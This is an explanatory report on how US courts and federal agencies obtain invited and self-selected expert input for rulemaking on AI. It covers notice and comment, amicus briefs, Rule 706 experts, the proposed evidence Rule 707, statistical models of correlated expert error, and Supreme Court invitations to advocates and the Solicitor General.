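# Invited and self-selected expert input in technical rulemaking on AI

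## How outside experts reach courts and regulators

Courts and government agencies in the United States make and apply rules on subjects that few of their members have studied, so they learn the technical facts from outsiders. They either choose experts and ask them (invited input) or open a channel for submissions and read what people decide to send (self-selected input). Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) draw on both.

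The federal judiciary is now considering whether a party to a lawsuit can show that an AI program's output is reliable without calling an expert witness, for example by citing published test results. The output might be an analysis, meant for a jury, concluding that one company copied another's code. Courts need outside experts to help answer this question because it depends on matters that legal training doesn't settle: how developers train such systems, how well a test on one set of cases predicts performance on another, and whether anyone outside the company can rerun the analysis. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, cited "the limits of the Committee's expertise on matters of technology" when it asked for public comment on a draft, proposed Rule 707. Some commenters wanted an expert every time, while others would accept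 unbiased validation tests. A year later the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided to put a revised draft before technology experts at its next meeting.

### Channels that anyone can use

The best-known open channel is notice and comment, the ordinary procedure by which federal agencies make binding rules. It comes from section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 statute now codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. The agency publishes a notice with its legal authority and either the text of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. It then gives "interested persons" a chance to submit "written data, views, or arguments". It must consider the relevant material and include a short statement of basis and purpose in the final rule. Commenters need no credentials, and nobody questions them under oath. In most rulemakings, the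 only public participation the Act requires is a chance to comment in writing, and oral hearings are optional, according to ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies agency procedure.

Section 553 does not cover military and foreign affairs, grants or government contracts, and its notice requirement does not apply to general statements of policy. An agency can therefore often skip notice and comment when it sets terms for the AI systems it buys or issues nonbinding guidance on AI, though many agencies ask for comments anyway.

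In a request for information, an agency publishes a list of questions outside, or before, any formal proposal, and anyone may answer. Section 553 has no clause on such requests, so agencies do not have the same duty to consider the replies as they do with comments on a proposed rule. These requests are common in AI policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) assembles 40 federal dockets on AI from ten agencies (a docket is the public file of one proceeding, including the comments received), covering both proposed rules and requests for information. The collection includes only dockets that led to some government response, counting guidance documents, white papers and reports. A reply to a request for information may therefore contribute to a report without affecting any binding rule.

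Outside experts can volunteer their views to a court through an amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Anderson (2015) recounts in *Frenemies of the Court* that at common law the friend was often literally a bystander. In one old English case, Sir George Treby, a member of Parliament, told the judges what Parliament had meant by a disputed statute, because he had been there when it passed. Today's amici include interest groups, government agencies, law professors and at least one high school student. The Supreme Court of the United States (2022) dropped the requirement that an amicus get the parties' consent or ask the Court's permission, effective January 2023. That was the last substantial barrier to filing, and what remains is mostly exhortation. Under the Court's Rule 37, as reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court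 Rule 37*, a brief may help if it raises relevant matter that the parties have not, and otherwise it "burdens the Court".

### Channels that work by invitation

Courts also ask for briefs. Anderson sorts amici into five types by their relationship to the court and the parties, and two of the five come at the court's request. The "Court's Lawyer" is appointed to argue a particular issue, and the "Invited Friend" is a person or group whose perspective the court wants. The other three (a party's ally, a neutral volunteer, and someone with a stake who narrowly missed becoming a party) usually select themselves. American usage calls all five "amici", which hides the difference between invited and self-selected input. Canadian courts keep "amicus curiae" for someone the court has asked. They call a volunteer an "intervener", who must show an interest in the case and offer something useful and different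 from the other submissions. The U.S. Tax Court's *Rule 151.1. Brief of an Amicus Curiae* (2023) allows the court to direct an amicus to file and an amicus to ask for leave to file.

A court-appointed expert gives evidence and can be cross-examined by the parties, unlike an amicus, who submits arguments. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may ask the parties for nominations and may appoint anyone they agree on or someone of the judge's own choosing. Judges seldom made such appointments in the period covered by *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993), a study for the research arm of the federal courts. Of the 431 trial judges who answered its survey, 86 had appointed an expert at least once. Those judges had little trouble finding people, largely because they used personal and professional contacts. In patent and trade-secret cases, the expert typically explained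 the technology to the judge instead of resolving disagreements between the parties' own experts. This is probably the nearest older parallel to what a judge would want in a case about AI.

Agencies invite advice through standing advisory committees, panels of outsiders they appoint to study a subject and make recommendations. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires each committee to have a written charter, a fair balance of viewpoints among its members and, with exceptions, open meetings. The agency can reject the committee's advice.

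Court rules come from another kind of panel, the rules committees, whose members the Chief Justice appoints for no more than six years in total. U.S. Courts' *Committee Membership Selection* lists the members as federal judges, practising lawyers, law professors, state chief justices and senior officials from the Justice Department and the federal public defenders. Each committee also has a "reporter", a prominent law professor who researches the law, drafts the rules and summarises the public comments. These are experts in law, and the list includes no engineers or computer scientists. According to U.S. Courts' *How the Rulemaking Process Works*, a draft must pass the advisory committee, a supervising Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference (the judiciary's policy-making body) and the Supreme Court. It then goes to Congress, which can block or change the rule by passing a law.

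### Who picks the expert, and who frames the question

These channels vary on two separate scales: how much the decision-maker controls which experts take part, and how much it controls the questions they address. At the other end of these scales, experts select themselves and set their own questions.

| Channel | Who picks the expert | Who frames the question |
|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert | The judge, sometimes from the parties' nominations | The judge |
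| Invited amicus | The court | The court |
| Agency advisory committee | The agency | The agency, through the charter; the panel may have some latitude |
| Judges' rules committee | The Chief Justice | The committee, often starting from an outside suggestion |
| Request for information | The expert | The agency, usually in broad questions |
| Notice and comment | The expert | The agency, by proposing a rule |
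| Uninvited amicus brief | The expert, in some courts with permission | The parties fix the dispute; the amicus chooses what to add |
| Petition for a new rule | The expert | The expert |

The petition in the last row is easy to overlook, but Section 553 also gives any interested person the right to ask an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, so an outsider can approach the agency first and choose the subject. In the other rows, openness on the first scale comes with less freedom on the second than people tend to assume. Anyone can comment on a proposed AI rule, but they are responding to the agency's text, including its definition of AI and its choice of which systems to cover. A researcher can write that the agency has asked the wrong question, but the agency may reasonably treat that comment as beside the point.

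Real proceedings mix invited and self-selected input. The clearest case is the rules committees, whose appointed members publish drafts for anyone to criticise. U.S. Courts' *How to Submit Input on a Pending Proposal* distinguishes three kinds of outside input, with different standing. A "comment" arrives during the formal window, usually six months, and the committee will consider it. An "informal comment" answers a committee's own request, perhaps at a small conference or on a call with interested groups. A "submission" is unsolicited and is not guaranteed consideration.

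Volunteering input through an open channel can also lead to an invitation to a closed one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, testified at a hearing on proposed Rule 707 in January 2026 and submitted a comment letter in February. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* called Roth's recommendations especially influential. In May, the minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules listed Roth among the invited guests.

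A group that cannot choose the speakers at an event can still try to choose what they talk about. Before a symposium that the evidence committee scheduled for October 2026, Lawyers for Civil Justice, an advocacy group of corporations and defence lawyers, published *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. If a group succeeds in setting the topics, it may shape the result more than one additional speaker would.

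### Deciding cases and making rules

Amicus briefs go to a court that must rule for one side of a dispute, while public comments go to an agency writing a rule that will apply to everyone it covers. A commenter can therefore propose a different definition or a lower threshold and see the agency adopt it word for word, whereas an amicus mostly helps one side win, with some hope of affecting the reasoning. An agency must also consider relevant comments and explain its rule. A court has no such duty to an amicus and, as Anderson points out, can simply ignore a brief that doesn't help. Judge Richard Posner, a well-known critic of amicus briefs, complained that most just repeat the arguments of the side they support.

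Amicus briefs and rulemaking comments are similar enough to compare as ways of informing people who are not specialists. In both, a generalist with the power to decide reads technical claims from someone who volunteered them, and usually no opponent has cross-examined the author. The rules of evidence do not bind amici, who can present an appeals court with new information that was not tested at trial. An appellate decision also acts partly like a rule, because lower courts must follow it in later cases. Anderson cites criticism that agencies, for their part, use amicus briefs to make policy without going through rulemaking.

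### Representation, influence and accuracy

Supporters and critics of these channels often have different benefits in mind, namely representation, influence or accuracy. Representation means that those with a stake are heard. Influence means a measured link between what a participant asked for or wrote and what the decision-maker then did. Accuracy means that a technical claim agrees with what tests, audits or later events show.

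Suppose an agency is writing a rule on face recognition. A vendor comments that the system's error rate is one in a thousand, and a civil liberties group comments that it is one in fifty. Both interests are represented. The agency bases its rule on the vendor's figure, so the vendor has influence. No one will know which figure is accurate until someone tests the system on the kind of photographs police use.

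Most defences of open channels are based on representation. According to Anderson, the usual argument for amicus briefs is that they provide democratic input into an otherwise undemocratic branch of government. That argument depends on knowing whom a brief represents, so Anderson wants every court to require disclosure of who wrote and paid for it. The federal appeals courts' rule-writers worked on new disclosure requirements for several years, but voted to withdraw the package after it had gone to the Supreme Court, according to the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

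Empirical research mostly measures influence, because researchers can compare comments with the final rule. Tran and colleagues repeat a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself prove that the group captured the regulator. Influence also does not show that the advice was right. Cecil and Willging found that court-appointed experts strongly affected case outcomes, but their evidence came from judges' accounts, and a judge who needed an expert to understand the technology is poorly placed to assess whether the expert was right.

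Accuracy is hard to establish in any technical field, and harder with AI because the companies under regulation hold much of the evidence. Tran and colleagues review work arguing that AI firms have concentrated control over the data and computing power researchers need to check claims independently, and that these firms also fund academic research. A related worry is information capture, in which one side gains control over a rule through the volume and complexity of the information it supplies. Tran and colleagues' own count gives little support to the idea that public comments alone do this, since businesses cited less evidence than universities or civil society groups did in comments of the same length. But a company can also gain an advantage by withholding its test results, which a count of citations would not detect. The explanatory note in the evidence committee's revised draft bears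 directly on this problem, as it would have judges consider whether independent evaluators have assessed a system and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it, for instance through research licences that are available in practice.

The evidence also goes out of date, because AI capabilities have been advancing faster than research on their effects. No single body can say what experts agree on. Commenters therefore cite recent work. In Tran and colleagues' collection, 41.9% of the citations to research articles were to preprints, papers that had not passed peer review when the comment was submitted. Of the distinct preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and that share will probably rise as more of them complete review.

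Amending a federal court rule generally takes about three years, according to U.S. Courts' *Pending Rules and Forms Amendments*. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the AI evidence rule more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. Careful test results submitted at the start of that process may be accurate but cover systems that few people still use by the end.

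## Why the way experts are chosen changes what is heard

Experts comment on a proposed rule when they think it is worth the effort, and they join an advisory panel when an official thinks of them. Neither route requires them to be right about the technology, so both can skew what a court or agency hears, though in different ways. Simple models show how this happens and when a crowd of self-interested commenters is more useful than it looks.

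### Who bothers to comment

Someone submits a comment when their own stake in the rule, multiplied by the chance of changing it, outweighs the time, effort and money that commenting takes.

In a hypothetical example, an agency proposes a rule on AI hiring software. A firm that sells the software has $50 million at stake, gives its comment a 1% chance of changing the rule, and would spend $40,000 on lawyers and engineers to write it. The comment is worth $500,000 to the firm, so the firm submits it. An academic who has tested such software for years sees the same 1% chance, but has a personal stake of only $5,000 and would give up $2,000 worth of working time. The comment is worth only $50 to the academic, who doesn't write it. The firm would still comment if its chance of changing the rule were one in a thousand, while the academic would need a chance above 40%.

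Job applicants are in an even weaker position. If the rule is worth $5 to each of ten million applicants, together they have $50 million at stake, as much as the firm does, but a 1% chance of gaining $5 is worth only five cents to each of them. *The Participation-Centered Model Meets Administrative Process* (Wagner, 2013) applies a model by the legal scholar Neil Komesar, in which a group takes part when its average stake per person exceeds its costs of organising, getting information and gaining access to the institution. Sometimes a subgroup that cares more than the rest speaks for everyone, as an advocacy organisation might for applicants.

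Expertise affects this calculation mainly by making information easier to obtain, which helps both academics and vendors because they already know the subject. A well-funded participant can also make participation harder for everyone else by filling the docket with technical material. This is one way to bring about the information capture that Wagner describes in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure*.

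A commenter's chance of changing a rule depends on what the agency would do without the comment. In *Formalizing the Theory*, a dissertation appendix that builds on a model by Brian Libgober, each potential commenter compares the rule the agency would write after hearing from them with the rule it would write based on its best guess. A computer scientist who thinks the proposed definition of AI is fine therefore has no reason to say so, and the docket fills with people who object to it. The appendix adds motives unrelated to the outcome, such as pleasing an organization's members or keeping the right to sue. These motives may explain why some academics do comment, but so might a sense of duty or a wish to be noticed.

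People with moderate views stay away for a related reason. Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2000), in *Meetings with costly participation*, modelled decisions that end in a compromise among those who attend, and gave US rulemaking as an example. A person attends only if doing so would move the compromise far enough to be worth the effort. Osborne's plain-language account, *Understanding Participatory Democracy*, describes a hypothetical meeting about homework at which five people want none and five want three hours a day. The compromise is the median, an hour and a half. Anyone who wants about that much can stay at home and get it anyway, while one more person who wants no homework would move the median to zero by attending.

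In the model, few people attend, those who do hold extreme positions, and small chance differences in attendance can change the result. Something like this happened at two successive hearings on fishing policy in Rhode Island. Turnout was lopsided between sport fishers, who wanted conservation, and commercial fishers, who wanted bigger catches, and the policy went first one way and then the other. Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2004), in a reply also titled *Meetings with Costly Participation*, corrected one of their examples, but moderates stayed away in the corrected version too. Turner and Weninger (2005), in *Meetings with Costly Participation*, tested the prediction with data on mid-Atlantic clam-fishing firms. Firms with extreme preferences were much more likely to attend the meetings that set regulations, and so were larger firms.

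These models concern what people want, whereas a technical opinion is a claim about what is true. But people's technical opinions are often related to what they want. An engineer who thinks a face recognition system works well in good light and badly at night has less reason to submit a comment than the manufacturer or someone who wants the system banned.

Lowering the cost of commenting would help, up to a point. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes an AI interface that would explain a proposed rule to lay readers, point them to the relevant parts of the record and help them frame comments in terms the agency must address. In the invented example, such a tool would produce one extra comment only if it cut the academic's cost from $2,000 to under $50.

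### What an invitation changes

An invitation gives the academic more reason to respond. A fee can cover the $2,000, and an invited academic can expect the agency to read the answer. Invitation can therefore bring in knowledgeable people with moderate views and little money at stake, whom an open channel is most likely to miss.

A judge or official who invites experts still has to find them, and one who isn't a specialist has to rely on indirect signs of knowledge. One sign is familiarity, which the judges in Cecil and Willging's survey often used. Another is reputation, but in AI a reputation may rest on work with systems that are several generations old. A third is agreement with the official's own views, because an expert whose views already sound sensible seems more competent than one whose views sound odd. An honest official can therefore end up with much the same list as one who chooses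 experts likely to back a decision.

Engstrom (2013) describes theories of "cultural" capture, in which an industry gets regulators to adopt its views without giving them any material reward. An agency captured in this way could sincerely look for neutral experts and still pick a panel that leans towards industry.

Experts who choose to comment have different interests, so some of their errors may cancel out. An inviter's blind spots, however, affect every choice of expert, usually in the same direction.

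### Two hundred comments against twelve invitees

Suppose an agency wants one number, such as the share of qualified applicants that a hiring program wrongly rejects, and simply averages the experts' estimates. The expected squared error of that average is:

bias² + variance × (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) / n

Here n is the number of experts. Bias is the distance between the truth and the value their estimates centre on. Variance measures how widely one expert's estimate scatters around that value, and correlation measures how closely the experts' individual errors move together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. This version treats all experts alike. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) gives a more general expression in which experts can differ in bias, variance and weight.

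If the errors are independent, the second term is the variance divided by n, which shrinks towards zero as more experts join. But if they are positively correlated, the term can't fall below the variance times the correlation, however many experts join. Adding experts from the same pool does not reduce the bias.

The figures below are invented, with the variance set at 1.

| Whose opinions | Number | Correlation | Bias | Expected squared error |
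|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open comments | 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.75 |
| Panel from a mildly biased inviter | 12 | 0.1 | 0.3 | about 0.27 |
| Panel from a strongly biased inviter | 12 | 0.1 | 0.8 | about 0.82 |

Raising the panel's bias from 0.3 to 0.8 triples its error, making it slightly less accurate than the open comments instead of much more accurate. With everything else fixed, the panel is more accurate as long as its bias stays below about 0.76. Adding comments hardly helps, since another 200 of the same kind would cut their error by only about 0.001. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. By that measure, the 200 comments here are equivalent to about two independent opinions, and the twelve invitees to nearly six.

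Members of the strongly biased panel would find it hard to notice the bias. Their errors are nearly independent, so they disagree with one another and the panel looks balanced, even though their estimates centre on the wrong figure.

This comparison depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.5 between comments. If the commenters' errors were as independent as the panel's, the error of the open comments would fall to about 0.35, and the panel would be more accurate only if its bias were below about 0.42. One reason to expect a high correlation is that members of a trade association share drafts. Another is that commenters may write with the same language model. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) had several older models comment on real federal proposals. One of them, gpt-5-mini, opposed the proposal in 5.1% of its claims, compared with 30.4% for human commenters. If thousands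 of people drafted with one such model, their comments would share its leanings. But the errors of invitees who trained together and read the same papers would also be correlated, so the 0.1 assumed for the panel may be too low.

An agency usually can't tell how much its sources have copied from each other. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) studied how to decide when each source is well understood but the correlation between them is unknown. With two possible actions and two possible truths, a decision-maker who wants the best worst-case result does best by relying on a single source and ignoring the rest.

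Davis-Stober and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about results on average. They find that a weighted average almost always beats trying to pick the best individual, even when the members are biased. On their analysis, the best person to add to a group is the one who differs most from the people already in it. An inviter who favours agreement will instead add people similar to the existing members. Real crowds also perform worse than the theory of independent, unbiased judges suggests. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that the crowd beat most of its members in fewer than 70% of forecasts, while artificial crowds of unbiased forecasters did so in practically all of theirs.

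### Weighing reasons

However, agencies and courts read arguments, so averaging is a poor description of how they use advice. One comment that points to a real flaw in a test can outweigh 199 that missed it. Spangher and colleagues used language models to match comments with final rules across 44 federal agencies, and estimated that agencies took wording directly from 26% of the matched comments on newly added provisions. In a survey cited by Tran and colleagues, former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

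This helps the open channel, because the number of people matters a great deal in a search. Suppose, in another invented example, that each commenter independently has a 1% chance of knowing the one fact that would change the rule. The chance that at least one of 200 commenters knows it is about 87%. For twelve invitees with the same individual chance, it is about 11%, and each would need a chance of roughly 15% to match the open channel. Well-chosen specialists might reach that level, but only if the agency already knows which speciality to look in.

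However, the agency has to recognise the fact among 200 comments, some of them written by people paid to make a weak argument look strong.

### The case for hearing from partisans

Economists have worked out when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people with a stake in the decision. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition between such people brings out all the relevant information. The paper assumes that the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold facts but can't get away with inventing them.

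A sceptical, well-informed reader may not need competing submissions to work out what a vendor has left out. Suppose a vendor submits its face recognition results for daylight but not for night. A reader who knows that night performance matters will assume the missing results are terrible. A vendor with mediocre night results would then do better to publish them, and so would the next worst, until only the vendor with the worst results withholds them. But a reader who has never thought about lighting will accept the daylight figure.

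Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between the parties isn't generally enough to make up for a reader's ignorance. It can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because any fact that hurts one side then helps another, and that side has a reason to disclose it. Where interests overlap, the reader needs both competition and scepticism.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, make a different argument for partisanship, based on effort. Suppose an official pays one investigator to look for evidence both for and against a rule. If the investigator finds strong evidence on each side, it cancels out and the official leaves things alone, just as if the investigator had found nothing. An official who can base pay only on the final decision therefore can't tell whether the investigator worked hard. With two investigators, one for each side, each is paid for moving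 the decision and so has a reason to look for evidence. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper that also considers paying for the information itself, likewise finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

In that model, the official makes sure each side has an advocate. An open docket does not guarantee this, because the sides that appear are those with enough to gain from commenting. Rossi and Stack (2023), in *Representative Rulemaking*, call it well established that regulated parties often dominate the part of the process that deals with a proposal's substance.

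### How well AI questions fit the theory

The case for partisan input therefore depends on experts having opposed interests and making checkable claims, and on the reader being able to check them, though strong opposition between the experts can partly make up for a reader's lack of skill. AI questions meet these conditions to varying degrees.

Some AI disputes have well-funded parties on opposing sides. A company that sells access to a closed model and one that releases its model for anyone to download may want different rules, and each has a motive to expose weak claims by the other. But both might resist a rule requiring them to publish failed safety tests. Researchers and advocacy groups would then have to oppose them, though their individual members have much less at stake.

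Opposition can also be less independent than it appears. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) linked donations from large US companies' foundations to comments on federal rules between 2003 and 2016. A company and a nonprofit were 76% more likely to comment on the same rule if the company's foundation had given to the nonprofit in the preceding year. Their comments were also more alike than those of other pairs on that rule, and the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment when nonprofits its foundation had recently funded also commented.

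The donations may have bought the nonprofits' opinions, or they may have helped nonprofits that already agreed with the donors to afford a comment. Bertrand and colleagues point out that even in the second case, the comment can mislead an agency that doesn't know about the money, because the agency treats the nonprofit's decision to write as an independent signal. Their data predate most AI rulemaking, but an agency could make the same mistake with a comment from a professor whose research an AI firm funds.

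Whether a claim can be checked depends on the question and on access. Anyone with the skill and computing power can rerun a published test on a model that is free to download, but without access they can't check a developer's account of its internal tests on an unreleased model. Nobody can check a forecast of what systems will do in three years by the time the agency needs it. Treating silence as a bad sign also fails if outsiders don't know which tests a developer has run. A regulator can draw conclusions from missing night-time results only if it has some reason to think that they exist or should exist.

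Opposing sides may bring different evidence. Tran and colleagues cite research on congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both political sides. When each side brings its own studies, a reader learns less from their disagreement than Milgrom and Roberts's argument would suggest, because neither side has tested the other's studies.

On AI, the last condition, a reader able to check the claims, is the hardest for courts to meet, because most judges have no engineer on staff. An agency can learn a good deal from one self-interested vendor if its staff can rerun a test or at least know which results to ask for. A judge without that help depends on a strong opponent to challenge the vendor, and for many questions about AI, no one has enough reason to take on that role.

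## How courts invite advocates and experts

When neither party in a lawsuit will make a particular legal argument, a court can ask an outsider to make it. The US Supreme Court has done this about once a year. Trial judges can also invite technical experts, but most of the judges Cecil and Willging surveyed had never appointed an expert.

### A lawyer for the undefended side

The Supreme Court sometimes takes a case in which the party that won in the lower court no longer defends the reasoning it won on. Often that party is the federal government, which has concluded that the lower court got the law wrong. This is a problem because the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and judges rely on each side to expose the weak points in the other's argument. The Court could turn the case away or reverse the lower court without hearing argument, but it usually invites a lawyer to argue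 the abandoned position as an amicus, as Morrison explains in *To Decide or Not to Decide, That is the Question* (2021).

*Green v. Brennan*, the subject of Bloomberg BNA's *When the Supreme Court Comes Calling* (2015), followed the usual steps for inviting an advocate. A Colorado postmaster claimed that discrimination had forced him out of his job. The Court had to decide whether the deadline for such a claim runs from the resignation or from the employer's last discriminatory act. The appeals court had chosen the last act. The government told the Supreme Court that it still wanted to win but would not defend the appeals court's reasoning, and suggested inviting someone who would.

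By custom, the search falls to the circuit justice, the member of the Court responsible for the region the case comes from. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's chambers asked Catherine Carroll, a partner at a Washington law firm, whether Carroll was free. After Carroll agreed, the Court issued a short order in late July inviting Carroll to argue for the appeals court's position, with a brief due in August. Carroll and the firm worked without pay, though an appointed lawyer can reclaim printing and travel costs. No written rule governs these arrangements. Jeffrey Lamken, who had argued more than 20 cases at the Court, did not know how Sotomayor chose Carroll, beyond Carroll's good reputation.

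The Court tells this kind of invited amicus which position to argue, so the amicus is no more neutral than a party's lawyer. The arrangement resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's model, in which an official makes sure each side has an advocate.

Adam Feldman searched the Supreme Court's orders for the standard wording of an invitation to argue as an amicus and found 51, as he reports in *The Invitation List* on his blog, Empirical SCOTUS. Invited lawyers who defended a lower court's decision lost far more often than they won, and the average majority was seven justices. Feldman suspects that the justices assign positions they already expect to fail. One exception was John Roberts, now the Chief Justice, who argued as an invited amicus in 1989 and won unanimously. The Court disavowed that decision less than ten years later, as Liptak (2016) recounts in *When Appointing Friends of the Court, Justices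 Are Friendliest Toward White Men*.

Some scholars think the Court should issue fewer of these invitations. Goldman, in *Should the Supreme Court Stop Inviting Amici Curiae*, counted 43 between 1954 and 2011 and judged 15 probably ill-advised. One objection is that parties are entitled to drop an argument, and the Court should not revive it to settle an uncontested question. Morrison finds most of the appointments justified, especially when the parties have abandoned a ruling that people outside the case depend on. In a 1983 case, the Reagan administration stopped defending the tax authority's refusal to grant a tax exemption to Bob Jones University, which had segregationist policies. Students at similar schools stood to lose from the change, and they had no lawyer in the case until the Court appointed one to defend the refusal.

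### Who gets the invitation

In a 2016 *Cornell Law Review* study, the law professor Katherine Shaw identified 59 lawyers who had received these invitations and examined their backgrounds. Of the last 26 appointments, 25 went to former Supreme Court clerks, according to Liptak. The other went to someone who had clerked for Justice Samuel Alito when he was an appeals court judge. About 10% of all the appointments went to women, and about 5% to lawyers who appeared to be black or Hispanic.

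Shaw concluded that both groups were less well represented among invited advocates than among Supreme Court advocates generally. For women, the gap comes mostly from earlier decades. Their share of invitations over the most recent decade was 23%, compared with a recent average of about 18% of all arguments, according to Law & Crime's *Lawyers Appointed to Argue Supreme Court Cases are Overwhelmingly White Males*. The Court made only 19 appointments in that decade, so appointing one more or one fewer woman would have changed the share by about five points. The comparison by race is rough. About 10% of the lawyers who argued most often between 2000 and 2012 were not white, but that figure covers more groups than Shaw's 5%.

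Shaw's main criticism is patronage. Arguing before the Supreme Court can make a lawyer's career, and the justices give these arguments to friends and former employees. Shaw compared this to how the government filled jobs before the nineteenth-century civil service reforms, and proposed that the justices take applications from any qualified lawyer, as they already do for clerkships.

Shaw also saw some good in the practice, because most of the appointed lawyers were making their first Supreme Court argument and so widened a small circle of regular advocates. Justice Elena Kagan has defended that small circle because good lawyering helps the Court make better decisions, but she was speaking of Supreme Court lawyers in general. An argument for experience doesn't support a practice that so often picks beginners. A better defence is that a justice knows a former clerk's legal work firsthand, but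 that knowledge is often old, since Feldman found an average of almost 17.5 years between the clerkship and the invitation.

The Court has since appointed more outside lawyers, including five in its 2024–25 term, according to Howe's *Justices appoint lawyer to argue restitution case in the fall*. All four lawyers whose careers Howe described in *Outside attorneys appointed to argue in two cases* had clerked for a justice.

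A former clerk is a reasonable choice for the work these lawyers do, which is nearly all legal argument. Morrison sorts the cases by the question on which the parties agreed, and each category is a legal question: whether the court has power to hear the case, what a statute means, or whether something is constitutional. In the 2012 litigation over the Affordable Care Act, one invited lawyer argued that a tax statute barred the lawsuit. The Court's record with such invitations is therefore very weak evidence of whether invited input is technically accurate. A justice who has watched a clerk reason about statutes has some basis for judging that clerk as an advocate, but no similar basis for choosing a machine learning expert.

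### Asking for the government's view

The Supreme Court also regularly invites advice from the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government and its agencies there. When someone asks the Court to hear a case in which the government isn't a party, the justices can vote to ask the Solicitor General whether they should take it. Elwood (2026), in *No invitation necessary*, dates the practice to 1957 and counts 10 or 11 requests a term.

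David Thompson and Melanie Wachtell collected data on every such request from the 1992 term to the 2004 term, as reported in Turtle Talk's *New Article on the Mystery of CFRs and CVSGs* (2009). The Court asked most often about intellectual property, antitrust, employee benefits and other fields with complex regulation. Federal agencies know a good deal about these subjects that judges don't, so these requests may be the closest the Court regularly comes to asking for specialist advice. The answers took about four and a half months on average.

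The Court followed the Solicitor General's recommendation on whether to hear the case 79.6% of the time. Its later decisions on who should win were only loosely related to those recommendations. The Court agreed to hear 34% of the cases in which it had invited the Solicitor General's views, compared with 0.9% of all petitions, but the invitation doesn't explain the whole difference because the justices ask about petitions that already interest them.

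The justices' rate of agreement with the Solicitor General has varied since then. It fell to 70% over six terms under President Obama, and in the last of those terms the justices rejected more than a third of the advice they had requested (Legal News, 2015). Four years later, under President Trump, they followed almost all of the Solicitor General's advice for the term, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Solicitor General Has High Court's Ear as Ideologies Meet* (2019). Shared ideology may explain the change, but so may chance, because with 10 or 11 requests a term, two disagreements can move the rate by about twenty points.

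Even if the justices regularly voted as the Solicitor General advised, that would not prove influence, because they might have voted the same way without the advice. *Solicitor General Influence and Agenda Setting on the U.S. Supreme Court* tries to address this problem by estimating how each justice would otherwise have voted. It finds that justices were significantly less likely to follow advice that went against important legal considerations. Whether the Court asked for the advice does not seem to matter much. The Solicitor General occasionally volunteers a view on whether the Court should hear a case, and by Elwood's figures the Court acted in line with that view in 15 of 18 resolved cases, excluding requests for emergency stays. However, the office chooses those cases carefully, which probably raises its success rate.

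### Experts for the trial judge

Most disputes over technical facts come up in trial courts, where a judge has several ways to get help. One is to appoint an expert witness under Rule 706. In most civil cases, the parties pay this expert in shares the judge sets. The parties can still call their own experts, and the judge may let the jury know which expert the court appointed.

A technical adviser helps the judge understand the evidence but does not add to it. The parties have no automatic right to question the adviser, and some courts have not let them see the adviser's report. A special master takes on a defined task for the judge, such as reviewing a company's financial records and reporting on them. In a tutorial, the judge has someone explain the basic science before ruling.

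Cecil and Willging began their survey in January 1988 by sending a questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges. They estimated that the judges who replied had appointed experts about 225 times under Rule 706. Just over half of the 86 judges who had appointed an expert had done so only once. One judge had done so more than twenty times, routinely appointing experts in asbestos cases where the two sides' doctors flatly contradicted each other.

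Judges had plenty of occasions to use the rule. Of 38 judges who had appointed an expert just once, 29 said their most recent trial involved scientific or technical evidence. Of the judges who answered the question, 87% thought appointed experts could help in at least some kinds of case. But judges regarded an appointment as an extraordinary step, for use only when the parties' own experts had left them unable to assess the facts. The parties rarely suggested appointing an expert, and judges often recognised the need only on the eve of trial, when it was late to start looking. Paying the expert was also difficult if one side had no money.

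These answers are almost forty years old, and judges may behave differently now. *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (Sidak, 2013) still described appointment as rarely used. Sidak, an economist who had served as a court-appointed expert for Judge Richard Posner, the critic of amicus briefs, recommended it for damages claims that need rigorous data analysis.

### The breast implant panels

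In the 1990s, thousands of plaintiffs sued manufacturers of silicone breast implants, claiming that the implants caused connective tissue diseases. Two federal judges each appointed a panel of neutral scientists. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) compares the two panels.

| | Oregon panel | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Robert Jones | Sam Pointer |
| Experts' position | Technical advisers | Rule 706 experts |
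| Task | Help the judge decide whether the plaintiffs' experts could testify | Record video testimony on what implants can cause, for use in later trials |
| Lawsuits covered | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Time taken | About 4 months | 3 years |
| Cost | About $76,000 | About $1 million, plus over $1 million for lawyers to represent the experts |
| Who paid | The parties | Mainly the judiciary |

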